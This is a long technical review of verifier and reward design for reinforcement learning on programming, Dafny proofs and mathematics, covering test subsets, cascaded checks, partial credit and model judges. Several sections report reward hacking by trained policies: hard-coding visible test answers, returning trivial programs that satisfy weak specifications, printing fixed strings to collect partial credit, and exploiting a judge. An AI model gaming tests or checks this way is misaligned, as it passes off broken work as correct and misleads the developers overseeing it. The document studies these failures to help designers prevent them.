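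*CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared several rankers on programming problems, both for picking the best of eight programs and as training rewards. SkyworkRM, a general-purpose reward model, picked better than AceCodeRM and the two smaller CodeScaler models, with 41.2% against 38.2% to 40.5%. As a training reward, it produced the weakest policy of the four, with an average score of 29.3% against 33.2% to 37.2%. The largest CodeScaler model did best at both tasks, so the two abilities are related, but a designer can't choose a training reward by its selection results.

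Their experiments also suggest that a syntax check may help more in training than the 1.3% in Orlanski and colleagues' study implies. A learned ranker sometimes gives broken code a high score, and training a policy on that score can teach it to write more broken code. Zhu and colleagues gave unparseable programs a reward of zero and transformed the ranker's scores so that every valid program received a positive reward. With both changes, the policy trained on SkyworkRM improved from 29.3% to 32.0%. They didn't test the syntax check separately, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from it.

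### Keeping the full suite behind the filter

Orlanski and colleagues see great potential for their approach in training, because filtering leaves fewer programs to rank or to run through the full suite. Orlanski argues in *corm project*, a post about the study, that reinforcement learning needs perfect accuracy and therefore complete test suites. Ranking the remaining programs is much riskier than running the full suite on them, because ranking doesn't meet that standard. A filter followed by the full suite does, provided the reward is all-or-nothing and the filter uses only the syntax check and tests from the suite.

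The study didn't measure the exact version, but its figures allow a rough estimate. On CodeContests, the ten-test filter handled 121 programs per second and left about 7% of them for the full suite, which handled 3 per second. If the survivors take as long to test as the average program, the two stages would process about 33 programs per second, 11 times the speed of the full suite alone. That is half the speed-up of the version with the larger ranker, but with no loss of accuracy. The same calculation gives a speed-up of 1.5 times on MBPP and only 1.2 times on HumanEval, because most programs there survive the filter.

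A designer would therefore be most tempted to skip the full suite on the easier problems and reward whatever passes the filter. HumanEval gives some idea of the errors this would introduce. About 23% of the distinct programs there were wrong, while one test removed about 8% of the output and ten tests removed about 19%. One test therefore missed more than half of the wrong programs, and ten tests missed perhaps a fifth. These were the first tests in the benchmark's list, so ten tests chosen at random might do better or worse. The estimate also comes from a model that had never been rewarded for passing these tests, so it may not hold for a model trained on that reward.

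## Rewarding on a subset of the tests: DeepCoder and AceReason-Nemotron

Agentica's *DeepCoder-14B-Preview*, an open programming model from Berkeley released in April 2025, was trained with a verifier that skipped most of the tests. For each problem, it ran only the 15 tests with the longest inputs, and a program earned 1 if it passed them all and 0 otherwise. Unlike stopping at the first failed test, this only approximates the reward from the full set, because a program can pass those 15 tests and fail one of the others.

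Running a subset of the tests mainly saves time on correct programs. Suppose a problem has 100 tests, half the programs are correct, and a wrong program fails each test with probability 0.2. A verifier that stops at the first failure runs about 52 tests per program on the full suite and about 10 on a subset of 15. As the policy improves, the ratio between the two grows from 3.5 when 20% of programs are correct to more than 6 when 80% are.

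Agentica used this reward to train a version of Qwen, already trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, on about 24,000 problems. Its score on LiveCodeBench v5 rose from 53.0% to 57.9% with outputs of up to 32,000 tokens, and to 60.6% with 64,000. The benchmark has its own problems and tests, so a policy that had only learned to pass the 15 tests with incorrect programs would not have improved.

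### How much 15 tests can miss

Let the full suite have $n$ tests, let a wrong program fail $f$ of them, and let the verifier pick $k$ tests at random. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ different sets of $k$ tests that it could pick. The program gets through only if all $k$ come from the $n-f$ tests that it passes, and there are $\binom{n-f}{k}$ such sets. Its chance of earning the full reward is therefore

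$$P = \frac{\binom{n-f}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

For a program that fails a single test, this reduces to $1-k/n$, or 0.85 with 15 tests out of 100. For a program that fails ten, it is $\frac{85}{100}\times\frac{84}{99}\times\cdots\times\frac{76}{91}$, or about 0.18. The table shows a wrong program's chance of passing for three subset sizes.

| Tests the program fails, out of 100 | Subset of 15 | Subset of 30 | Subset of 50 |
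|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 70% | 50% |
| 2 | 72% | 49% | 25% |
| 5 | 44% | 16% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 18% | 2.3% | 0.06% |

Running extra tests is very effective at catching badly broken programs but does little to catch near-misses, meaning wrong programs that fail only one or two tests. To bring the chance that a wrong program passes down to 5%, the verifier needs 25 tests if the program fails ten and 95 if it fails one, which saves little over running all 100.

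Near-misses probably also become more common among the wrong programs as training goes on, because the reward weeds out badly broken programs more easily. Suppose that early in training 90% of wrong programs fail ten tests and 10% fail one. A random sample of 15 tests would accept about 25% of the wrong programs. If the two kinds later become equally common, a sample of the same size would accept about 52%, so the false positive rate would roughly double even if the policy had not exploited anything.

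DeepCoder used the 15 longest inputs rather than a random sample, so the formula doesn't give its error rate. For any particular bug, these inputs will tend to catch it always or never. A program that is too slow for large inputs will probably fail several of them, but one that goes wrong only on single-element lists will pass them all if the suite has at least 15 longer inputs. Missing small-input bugs is the more worrying problem, because the gap is the same on every problem, whereas a random subset leaves different gaps on different problems. A policy could in principle learn that tiny inputs never count.

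### A sudden fall and a plateau

*AceReason-Nemotron*, published by NVIDIA in May 2025, instead rewarded a program only if it passed every test, despite the time this took. In DeepCoder's training set, it found wrong programs that passed all the selected tests but failed the official ones, though it doesn't report how many.

To see whether such gaps matter, the team mixed problems with weak tests, including unfiltered ones from sources like DeepCoder's, into its own training data. Accuracy on held-out problems dropped suddenly partway through the run. The team suspects that the policy had learned to ignore corner cases, or to write brute-force solutions that are too slow for the official tests. Even DeepCoder's long test inputs may not expose slow programs, because inputs of the same length can require very different amounts of work. Chambon and colleagues found that length was usually a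 poor guide to running time.

This is the most direct evidence against DeepCoder's approach, but it is limited. The added data changed the problems as well as the tests, the results are curves from single ablations, and the proposed causes are guesses. A clean comparison would train on the same problems twice, once with 15 tests and once with all of them. The ablation does support the claim that weak tests can harm training late, after a period when everything looks fine. A designer who tries a subset for only the first few hundred steps could easily miss the damage.

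The final scores don't settle the matter either, because AceReason trained on mathematics before code. Its 14-billion-parameter model reached 61.1% on LiveCodeBench v5, against 57.9% for DeepCoder, which started from the same model and had about the same output length. The mathematics training alone had already brought AceReason to between 58% and 59%. Training on code then added about 2.5 points, while training with DeepCoder's 15 tests added 4.9 points from a lower starting point.

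In a second ablation, the team added problems with faulty tests, meaning that nobody could confirm the tests were right or that the official solution failed some of them. This time accuracy levelled off early. The team hypothesizes that the policy gives up correct algorithms because the verifier keeps rejecting them, and then lacks them on similar problems later.

Faulty tests mislead the policy only on some problems. If the tests reject every program, the policy learns nothing from that problem. But if they accept some correct programs and reject others, or accept a wrong program that happens to reproduce a wrong expected output, the policy learns to prefer the programs that passed. A filter that runs a known solution through all the tests, like the one the Skywork team used, catches many of these problems but misses those where the tests accept one correct algorithm and reject another.

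AceReason-Nemotron dropped interactive problems and those with several valid answers, for which simply comparing outputs would give wrong results, and looked for tests that covered tricky and extreme cases. It also dropped problems that DeepSeek-R1 failed to solve in eight attempts. This left only 8,520 problems, about a third as many as DeepCoder used.

### The same tests every time, or a new draw

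A verifier that can run only 15 tests per check could draw a new random 15 each time instead of reusing a fixed set. This takes the same compute, and the false positive rate measured before training would be the same. Suppose each problem has 100 tests and a near-miss program that fails one of them. If the designer picks 15 random tests for each problem once, the verifier will accept the near-miss on about 85% of problems and reject it on the rest. If the verifier draws 15 new tests for each check, it will accept the near-miss 85% of the time on every problem.

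During training, a fixed subset gives the near-miss and the correct program the same reward on those 85 problems every time, so training on them doesn't favor the correct one. If a new subset is drawn each time, the correct program earns 1 on every problem and the near-miss earns 0.85 on average. Over six passes through the training set, a near-miss that the policy writes once per pass has only a 38% chance of passing every time.

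Suppose a group of eight contains four correct programs and four near-misses that all fail the same test. The full suite would give each correct program an advantage of +1 and each near-miss −1. A fixed subset without that test accepts all eight, so every advantage is zero. Now suppose the verifier draws tests at random, and each draw has a 15% chance of including that test. If it draws separately for each program, at least one near-miss fails 48% of the time, and the average advantage of a near-miss is about −0.2. If the whole group shares one draw, all four near-misses fail together 15% of the time, and the average is −0.15. Both kinds of random draw move the policy in the right direction on average, but with about a fifth or less of the strength the full suite would give.

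Sharing the draw ensures that identical programs in a group get the same reward, which is an advantage over separate draws. With separate draws, eight copies of the same nearly correct program would get different rewards by luck, and training would favor the lucky copies. These errors cancel out in the long run but add noise to each step. I expect the choice between shared and separate draws to matter much less than the choice between new draws and a fixed subset.

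Drawing a new subset of tests doesn't help when the group contains no correct program. On a hard problem, a group may contain one near-miss that fails one test in 100 and seven badly broken programs. All eight would fail the full suite, so the policy would get no training signal. The near-miss would pass a random 15 tests 85% of the time and usually get the highest possible advantage. Rewarding it can be useful, since it may be close to a correct program, and this could be part of why DeepCoder's policy improved so much. But once the policy writes mostly near-misses on such a problem, there is little signal left to improve it further. Running the full suite on an occasional sample of programs can correct the average reward, but it adds noise.

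A compromise is to keep a few tests that have caught many wrong programs and draw the rest at random. With five fixed tests and ten new ones from the other 95, the fixed tests reject most of the broken programs, and a program whose only failing test is outside those five is still rejected about 10.5% of the time.

### Tests that the policy can see

So far the policy has had to find gaps in the tests by trial and error, but finding them is easier if it can read the tests. Programming problems usually include a few worked examples, and a verifier that runs only those examples will give full reward to a program that only returns hardcoded answers to them.

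Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) created this situation on purpose in *SimHack*. They trained two small Qwen3 models on 950 medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site. A program earned 0.5 for compiling and another 3 if it passed either the complete suite or just the examples in the prompt. They counted a program as a hack only if it passed every example and none of the other tests, so that a decent algorithm that missed an edge case would not count.

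At the start of training, most programs that passed only the examples were ordinary wrong attempts, and clear hard-coding was much rarer. Yet hard-coding eventually dominated. Both kinds of program earned the same reward, so hard-coding probably spread because it carries over better to other problems. Storing the printed answers works on every problem, while a flawed algorithm that happens to fit two examples is of no use on the next one. This fits the idea that a policy learns a single shortcut that works across problems more easily than many different ones.

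The prompts made hard-coding the answers easier. They asked for "the most minimalist" code and told the policy that the code should pass the examples shown, so a policy that hard-coded the answers was arguably following instructions. The experiment is best read as a worst case, because the subset was tiny, fixed, visible and named in the prompt.

Most of the 325 runs that Deng and colleagues collected used a different loophole, which let the policy supply its own tests. In those runs, a policy that hacked more often before training did not necessarily reach a 50% hack rate sooner. Starting with the easy problems tended to make policies reach that rate sooner, perhaps because fewer correct programs then compete with the hacks later in training. Taking more rollouts per problem also tended to speed this up, probably because a larger group is more likely to contain the first rare hack. A subset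 of tests that is safe with eight rollouts per problem may therefore not be safe with 64.

A policy can also learn to fit visible tests from training on a different exploit. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) trained models on arithmetic puzzles in which the policy returned both its solution and the file that checked it. The models' exploits during training involved changing the check or the puzzle, not fitting known tests. The trained models were then given HumanEval problems with up to three visible tests and the rest hidden. Among programs that passed the visible tests, the share that copied the tests' expected answers or returned a suitable constant had risen from 3% to 38% for one model and from 4% to 41% for another. On harder LeetCode problems, the share reached at most 14%.

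These models had first learned from about 15,600 worked solutions by a stronger model, 1.2% of which were hacks. Most of the models trained without those examples never learned to hack. The percentages also depend on the judgement of a small language model, which had moderate to substantial agreement with human reviewers. Khalifa and colleagues told it not to count ordinary bugs as hacks, such as a general method that misses a boundary case. That distinction is right for diagnosing a policy's habits, but a verifier that runs only the visible tests can't tell hacks from ordinary bugs and rewards both when they pass.

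A model gains nothing from the same habit when the tests are hidden. *X-Coder* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) inspected 700 rollouts by a trained programming model on LiveCodeBench v6 and found hacking patterns in 60. Of these, 56 hard-coded the sample inputs and outputs, and four printed a constant or made a similar guess. Fifty-nine of the 60 failed all the hidden tests. The other also contained a correct general algorithm, so its hard-coded answers made no difference.

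The hidden tests show only that hard-coding didn't inflate the benchmark score, so the habit may still be harmful. During training, Wu and colleagues rewarded programs with five times the share of tests passed. If a suite of 15 tests includes two printed examples, storing their answers earns a reward of 0.67 under that rule and nothing under an all-or-nothing rule. It is unclear whether the model learned the habit this way, but the researchers describe the policy as playing for partial rewards late in training.

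DeepCoder's rule seems to guard fairly well against programs that merely store the printed examples. These examples are usually short, so the 15 longest inputs will seldom include them, and such a program should earn nothing. The exception is a problem with so few tests that the examples are selected anyway. Whatever rule a designer uses to pick a subset, passing the printed examples alone should never be enough to earn the reward.

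### Stricter tests reject correct programs too

If 15 tests accept too many programs that are almost correct, researchers can add more and harder tests. Contest sites rarely publish their full test suites, so researchers mostly have language models write the missing tests, and some of those tests are wrong. Under an all-or-nothing reward, a single wrong test can reject a correct program, so each added test increases that risk.

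Wu and colleagues obtained the expected output for each test by running eight solutions from a language model and taking the most common answer. On problems with known outputs, 5.27% of these answers were wrong. If the errors were independent, 56% of problems with 15 tests and 99.6% of problems with 100 tests would have at least one wrong answer, so training on an all-or-nothing reward would be very unlikely to work.

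Fortunately, the errors cluster. When the researchers checked 150 of their own synthetic tasks by hand, they found wrong expected outputs in 12.7% of them. Nearly all came from a single fault that produced tests with empty outputs, which a simple filter can detect. A few problems with many bad tests do much less harm than many problems with one bad test each. A problem with many bad tests usually rejects every program and wastes some computation, but one with a single bad test seems sound while rejecting correct programs.

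Chambon and colleagues ran into the same trade-off when they added 430,215 new correctness tests to a large contest dataset. If a program previously considered correct fails a new test, the test may be invalid, the program may be wrong, or the problem may be unsuitable for this kind of checking. They kept a new test only when human solutions agreed on its output, and discarded problems with too few correct solutions or too many doubtful ones. This left 2,723 of the 12,275 problems. They accepted the loss to get more reliable verdicts, but a team with a smaller dataset might not be able to discard so many problems.

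*Klear-CodeTest* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a similar safeguard on a larger scale. A language model wrote programs that generated 80 ordinary and 20 extreme inputs per problem, and the researchers kept an input only if two known solutions gave the same output. This left 27,965 problems with an average of 86 tests each. The researchers report that training on these tests was steadier and gave better scores, especially on medium and hard problems.

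Agreement between two solutions doesn't help when a problem has several valid answers, as about a quarter of problems on the contest site Codeforces do. Each of these problems needs its own checking program. Fu and colleagues had a language model write one for each of 700 problems, and counted a program as valid if it passed more than 95% of 100 tests. Only 334 programs were valid at first, and 426 were after the model reviewed and repaired its work, which still left almost two in five unusable.

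In *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) report the most useful experiment for anyone choosing a subset. They held the number of tests at about 40 per problem and varied only which tests they used. First they had a language model write nearly correct programs and kept those that passed some but not all of the existing tests. They then asked for new tests that would break at least one of these programs. They grouped all the tests by which faulty programs each one caught and picked representatives from every group, so that the 40 would not all catch the same mistake. The table shows Qwen3-32B's LiveCodeBench scores after training on about 3,300 problems with each set of tests and an all-or-nothing reward.

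| Tests used for the reward, about 40 per problem | LiveCodeBench score |
|---|---|
| Existing tests | 65.41 |
| Existing tests, selected for variety | 66.91 |
| New tests added, no selection for variety | 66.82 |
| New tests added, selected for variety | 67.84 |
| New tests added, selected for variety, no filter for invalid tests | 66.02 |

Choosing a more varied subset of the existing tests gained 1.5 points without increasing the compute needed for each check. The selection requires running every test on a collection of faulty programs, but only once, before training. Sorting by input length adds no compute, but on this evidence the saving is probably not worthwhile. The table has no error bars and the benchmark has only a few hundred problems, so the order of the two middle results is meaningless, though the overall pattern is believable.

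The filter removed about 30% of the generated tests because they broke the rules of the problem. Leaving it out lowered the score by 1.8 points (last row), three quarters of the gain from the better tests. A manual inspection found that about 10% of the accepted tests were still invalid. If these were spread randomly across problems, fewer than 2% of problems would have 40 valid tests, so either the invalid tests are also concentrated in certain problems or most correct programs pass them anyway.

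Zhang and colleagues changed the reward to try to reduce the effect of the remaining errors. A program received 1.1 for passing every test, −0.1 for passing none, and otherwise a tenth of the share of tests it passed. The change improved the score less with their best tests (from 67.84 to 68.39) than without the filter (from 66.02 to 67.21). Partial credit can distort training even though it is at most 0.1. When no program in a group passes every test, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the small differences in reward, and the policy learns from them as strongly as it would from real successes.

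## Partial credit for passing the cheap check: training on Dafny proofs

Some cascades also give a small reward for passing the quick check. Tan tried this in a master's thesis on training models to write verified Dafny programs. The quick check was whether the program builds, and the full check was a proof that it meets its specification. Rewarding the build gives a learning signal to a policy that can't yet prove anything, but it can also lead the policy to keep writing programs that build without passing the full check.

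A Dafny program includes its own specification. Preconditions define which inputs a method accepts, and postconditions define what must be true of its output. For a method that adds the numbers from 1 to $n$, the postcondition might be that the result equals $n(n+1)/2$. The programmer usually has to add hints too, such as a loop invariant, which is a fact that stays true after every pass through a loop. Dafny turns these into logical conditions and passes them to an automatic solver. If the solver succeeds, the program meets its specification on every permitted input. The solver may fail because the program is wrong or because the hints are too weak for it to finish.

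### A build first, then a proof

Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 618 programming tasks and used another 265 for validation. Each prompt contained a description, a formal specification and an empty method to fill in, and the policy wrote eight programs per prompt. The verifier first built each program with proof checking off, then attempted the proof only if the build succeeded. A program earned 1.0 if it verified, 0.1 if it only built, and 0 otherwise. Programs that changed the pre- or postconditions, or used Dafny's commands for skipping a proof, also earned 0.

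Using the build check only to decide which programs go to the prover saves time without changing the verification result, because a program with a syntax or type error can't verify. The saving can be worthwhile because proving can take longer than compiling. In *SpecRL*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write Dafny specifications, and scoring took 47.8% of each training step. Proving took 53.5% of the Dafny part of that scoring time, and compiling took 18.6%. Tan's policy had a mean validation reward of 0.022 before training, so at most 22% of its programs could have earned the build credit, and the gate probably skipped most of the proof attempts.

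The 0.1 makes the reward approximate, because programs that build but don't verify get more than they would under an all-or-nothing reward for the proof. It also reduces the share of solver calls that the build check avoids. As the policy learns to write more programs that build, more of them go to the solver, whether or not more of them verify.

Validation reward rose to 0.581 at step 430. By step 500 it had fallen to 0.539, while training reward had reached 0.752, which suggests overfitting. The whole run took about 199,662 verifier calls. Tan's abstract reports a rise in verified reward from 2.2% to 58.1%, but these figures are mean rewards that include the build credit. If every program that failed to verify had still built, a mean of 0.581 would correspond to 53.4% of programs verifying. The share that verified is therefore between 53% and 58%, so the build credit barely inflates the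 result, but many of the proofs were of little value.

### Valid proofs of weak specifications

Tan examined the five validation prompts whose outputs the run had logged at every checkpoint. One task was about packing cowbells, but its postcondition required only that the answer not be negative, and the policy learned to return zero. Another asked for the remaining area of a farm. Its specification included a helper function that computed exactly that, and the policy called it. Both proofs are valid, but the cowbell specification is too weak to rule out wrong answers, and the farm specification, though accurate, contains the solution.

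These failures were the main problem in the run, and they came from the full check, not from staging. If Tan had dropped the build check and its 0.1 partial credit and attempted a proof of every program, the same programs would still have earned 1.0.

The tasks came from *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), which tests whether models can write verified code in Dafny, Lean and Verus. It reports that in an inspected sample of successful outputs across the three languages, roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. Weak specifications are probably more common among the successes of a small model that can verify only the easiest tasks.

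Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the collection for faithfulness to the description, leakage of the solution and difficulty. The filter kept 1,149 tasks, including only 196 of the 677 from APPS, the source of the first run's data. It may have removed some of the other APPS tasks because they were too easy.

A designer can also test a specification before training by checking whether it rejects wrong outputs. Huang and colleagues ran each program on sample inputs, had a language model alter the outputs, and counted how many of these wrong outputs the specification rejected. They made 58,256 such tests for 5,002 programs, at a cost of about $250. Almost any of these tests would have exposed the cowbell specification. They would not have caught the farm specification, which rejects every wrong area, so leakage needs a separate check.

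Tests and model judges both miss some errors. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AuXSpec*, generated Lean specifications that had to pass both, then reviewed 300 of them by hand and found errors in 21 (7%). That is still probably much lower than the error rate Tan started with.

The problem gets worse when the policy writes its own specifications. In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) first rewarded Dafny specifications that compiled and that the program provably met. The verification rate rose, but the share of specifications at least as strong as the reference kept falling, because the policy left out clauses it couldn't prove. Adding a reward for matching or exceeding the reference's strength stopped the decline but slightly lowered the verification rate.

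### What normalisation does to a reward of 0.1

Tan's second fault does come from the staging. In the logged outputs, the policy converged on short, repetitive programs, some of which built but did not verify. The credit of 0.1 for building can cause this even though a proof receives ten times as much. Group normalisation magnifies the small credit when no program in the group scores higher, as with the partial credit that Zhang and colleagues gave for passing some of the tests.

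Suppose four programs in a group of eight build, four don't, and none verifies. The mean reward is 0.05 and so is the standard deviation, so each program that builds gets an advantage of

$$\frac{0.1-0.05}{0.05} = +1$$

If the same four programs had verified and earned 1.0, the mean and standard deviation would both have been 0.5, and the advantage would again have been +1. Cutting the partial credit to 0.01 would leave the advantage practically unchanged, because the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor.

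With one proof and seven builds, the mean reward is 0.2125 and the standard deviation is about 0.298, so the proof gets an advantage of +2.65 and each build gets −0.38. The table gives the advantages for a few mixtures.

| Group of eight | Verified | Built only | Did not build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 build, 4 don't | – | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 build, 1 doesn't | – | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 1 verifies, 7 build | +2.65 | −0.38 | – |
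| 1 verifies, 4 build, 3 don't | +2.62 | −0.24 | −0.56 |

The partial credit therefore causes trouble only in groups without a proof. Early in Tan's run, the great majority of groups had none. At most 2.2% of programs verified before training, so if the training tasks were about as hard as the validation tasks, at least $0.978^8$, or 84%, of groups had no proof. In a batch of 16 prompts, the policy could learn only how to write programs that build from 13 or more of the groups.

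A less obvious drawback is that partial credit probably discourages the kind of attempt that might eventually succeed on the hardest tasks. Once the policy reliably writes programs that build for a task it can't solve, a program that fails to build gets −2.65 (second row of the table), the strongest penalty possible in a group of eight. A serious proof attempt, with new invariants and helper lemmas, has many more places for a type error than a nearly empty method.

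Larger groups need smaller credits. Let the credit be $c$, and let a group of $G$ contain one full success and $b$ programs that earn only the credit. The group's mean is $(1+cb)/G$, so the credit is above the mean whenever

$$c\,(G-b) > 1$$

This condition is easiest to satisfy when $b=1$, so a credit no larger than $1/(G-1)$ can never earn a positive advantage in a group that contains a full success. The limit is 0.14 for groups of eight, which puts Tan's 0.1 below it, but only 0.03 for groups of 32.

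### A controlled test of partial credit

Tan never ran the same training without the 0.1, and five prompts are too few to show much. Weak specifications would also produce short, repetitive programs on their own. *Agnostics* (2025), a system for training models to code in less common programming languages, provides better evidence. Its team trained Qwen 3 4B to solve contest problems in Lua, once with an all-or-nothing reward and twice with an added credit of 0.2 for programs that ran without an error but printed a wrong answer.

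On held-out problems from the same source, the policy trained with all-or-nothing reward solved 24.8%, while the two trained with partial credit solved 13.3% and 15.6%. On a second benchmark the gap was smaller, at 23.0% against 18.6% and 20.2%, and may be noise, since two other runs with all-or-nothing reward scored 19.9% and 21.6%. During training, reward from partial credit rose faster than reward from full solutions. The policy often wrote that it was giving a draft, followed by a program that printed a fixed string unrelated to the problem.

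The credit was well over the limit for the team's groups of 32. If one program in a group is correct, ten run but give wrong answers, and 21 crash, the mean reward is 0.094 and each of the ten wrong programs gets an advantage of about +0.57. So the policy would have learned to print wrong answers even on problems it could sometimes solve. Tan's smaller credit and smaller groups avoid this, so the damage there was probably milder.

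### What Tan changed afterwards

Filtering the tasks made rewards much harder to earn. In a second single-attempt run, with 919 training tasks and 230 held out, mean reward on the held-out tasks rose from 0.003 to 0.247 by step 120, then fell to 0.097 by step 150. Training reward also fell, from 0.197 to 0.090, so overfitting doesn't explain the drop. If every program had built and none had verified, the mean reward would have been 0.100. The final policy may therefore have produced almost no verified programs, although the abstract treats 9.7% as its pass rate.

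In the next run, Tan gave the policy Dafny's error messages and let it try again, up to four times. A proof on the first attempt earned 1.0, and each further attempt multiplied that by 0.75. The penalty was now 0.5 for changing the specification or bypassing the proof, and 0.1 for an answer in the wrong format. Programs that built but did not verify still earned 0.1.

The share of held-out tasks verified within four attempts rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. This is a fairer comparison than the abstract's rise from 9.7%, which also reflects a switch from a 7-billion-parameter model to a 30-billion one and more attempts. The policy learned the stages in order of difficulty. Format errors fell from about 70% of validation attempts to 1% or 2%, and successful builds rose from about 5% to 67%, but successful proofs rose only from 1–2% to about 10%. At the end of training, the solver still failed to verify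 most of the programs that reached it.

The policy rarely repaired a failed proof. Of 558 logged training rollouts in which the first attempt failed, only 14 later succeeded, and in 293 the edits shrank to nothing or almost nothing. In one of these, the first attempt contained a loop with an invariant that Dafny couldn't prove, and the second was an empty method body. Both programs built but failed to verify, so both qualified for the same 0.1 reward, and the policy had no incentive to keep the better one. It's unclear how much the partial credit contributed to the shift toward empty edits.

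### When a cheap check may pay

A quick check that every correct output must pass can always serve as a gate. Whether passing it should also earn partial credit depends first on how often the policy earns the full reward. *RLVP* (2026), a study of rewards for the steps an agent takes, argues that extra credit helps only when every rollout in a group gets the same reward for its final outcome, and only for progress the policy can make. If a reasonable share of groups already contains both successes and failures, partial credit for passing the check adds little and the designer can leave it out.

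That share can be surprisingly small. *Agnostics* also trained Qwen 3 4B on Fortran with no partial credit. The starting model solved the training problems in only 158 of about 172,000 attempts (0.09%), so at most 3% of its groups would have contained a success. Training still raised its benchmark score from 0% to 15%. A designer with a few thousand problems and large groups should probably try the all-or-nothing reward first. Tan had 618 problems and groups of eight, which makes a much better case for partial credit.

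Partial credit should also depend on whether an output can pass the check without attempting the task. Whether a program builds is a poor test of progress because an empty method can build. *FormaRL* (2025) trained models to translate mathematics into formal statements and required each statement to pass both a syntax check and a check that it matched the problem. When the researchers rewarded syntax alone, the policy quickly learned to repeat one simple, irrelevant statement. The syntax check was still useful as a gate, because without it the policy copied natural language from the problem into its answer.

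Huang and colleagues rewarded early stages more successfully, but they had to deny reward to trivial answers. They gave 0.05 for readable code, 0.15 for compiling, 0.30 for verifying and up to 0.50 for rejecting wrong outputs. Under those rules, an empty specification that verified would earn 0.50, while a meaningful one that compiled but failed its proof would earn 0.20. They therefore gave vacuous specifications nothing. They also rewarded rejecting wrong outputs only after the proof succeeded. When they removed the proof stage, specifications rejected more wrong outputs, but the share that verified fell below its level before reinforcement learning.

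If a designer does give partial credit, the simplest way to keep it at its intended weight is to stop dividing by the standard deviation, as a variant called Dr. GRPO does. In the group with four builds and no proof, each build then gets +0.05, a tenth of the +0.5 it would get if the four had verified. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that dropping the division improved results when rewards were dense and noisy, and made little difference when they were sparse and reliable. Dropping it also changes the balance between tasks. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), the division gives extra weight to very hard and very easy prompts, and a designer may want to keep some of that weight on the hard ones.

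The partial credit should also be temporary. *DHRCL* (2026), a study of staged rewards for code, found that moving between stages according to the policy's progress worked better than adding fixed rewards together or switching at set times. For Dafny, that would mean rewarding builds until most programs build, then rewarding only proofs. The build check can still reject broken programs after that.

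## Rechecking rejected answers: rule-based and model-based checks in mathematics

A program that fails one test is wrong, so a cascade of tests can stop at a failure but not at a pass. For mathematics, a cascade can stop once a simple rule matches the answer to the answer key, because that answer is almost certainly right. An answer that doesn't match may still be correct in another form. Some designers therefore accept every match and send only the rejected answers to a *judge*, a language model that decides whether they are equivalent to the key. In two studies from 2025, this raised average benchmark scores by two to three points, with overheads of 6% and 26%. The judge also gives the policy a second check to exploit, and in one of the studies a policy exploited the judge until training collapsed.

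### How a rule rejects a correct answer

A rule-based verifier extracts the final answer, standardizes its notation and compares it with the answer key as text or algebra. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a correct answer, 12/36, that a rule may reject because the key lists 1/3. Other cases, such as an angle of 45° when the key has π/4, require some understanding of the question.

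*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular rule-based verifiers on a strong model's answers to problems from four mathematics datasets, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the ground truth. About 99% or more of the answers the verifiers accepted were correct. But they rejected 5% to 22% of the correct answers, depending on the verifier and the dataset, and 42% to 65% of the correct answers to general science questions. They also rejected more of the correct answers from stronger models, apparently because only those models solve the problems whose answers are hard to compare.

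Better rules can fix some of this without a judge. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same equivalent answers. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of one configuration's failures. But looser rules can also accept wrong answers. The same audit found a verifier that accepted answers off by one whenever the key was 10,000 or more. In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, policies learned to exploit this kind of uniform tolerance.

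A policy can learn to avoid some false negatives. When Egashira and colleagues rejected every correct answer written in English, one of their models learned to answer in Chinese and then improved as usual. But a policy can't learn to avoid rejections that depend on the answer key, because it has no access to the key. If the key gives one angle in radians and the next in degrees, no single choice of unit will match both.

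### Sending only the rejects to a judge

Huang and colleagues built their cascade from a rule-based verifier and a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, which judged only the answers the verifier rejected. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on DeepscaleR, a collection of mathematics problems, once with the rule-based verifier alone and once with the cascade. The average score on six benchmarks was 55.0 with the rule-based verifier and 57.3 with the cascade. Training with the cascade took 25.7% longer, but giving the rule-only run more compute didn't close the gap in scores.

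Adding the rule saved work and improved accuracy. On DeepscaleR, the small judge alone missed 23% of correct answers, partly because it overthought easy comparisons, while the cascade of rule and judge missed 3%.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, measured how often rules reject correct answers in a collection of more than 250,000 problems. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote four answers to each problem, and a rule rejected 226,000 of the answers. Two larger language models both judged 87,000 of the rejected answers (38.5%) to be correct, and a manual check of 200 found only one mistake. If the rule accepted nearly all the other answers, it missed roughly 10% of all correct answers, in line with Huang and colleagues' results.

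TinyV trains a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, also called TinyV, to answer only "True" or "False". A version that reasoned first was too slow to be practical. The training runs used 5,000 hard problems selected because the rule had already rejected correct answers to them, so the results show close to the largest benefit one could expect. In an earlier run on similar problems, the rule found no correct answer in half of the groups early in training, while the larger models found none in only 35%. In the remaining 15% of groups, the policy couldn't learn from a correct answer because the rule had rejected it.

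| Test | Rule alone | Rule, then TinyV |
|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% |
| MATH | 72.4% | 73.4% |
| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% |
| Olympiad | 31.7% | 32.4% |

For Qwen2.5-7B, nearly all of the gain came from HardVerify-Math, a benchmark of hard-to-compare answers that the team built and scored with a language model. On the other three benchmarks, the average gain was about 0.2 points, though it was 1.6 for a second model, which is specialised in mathematics. The team scored those three with a rule, which may hide some of the benefit, because a policy trained with TinyV has less reason to write answers in the standard form.

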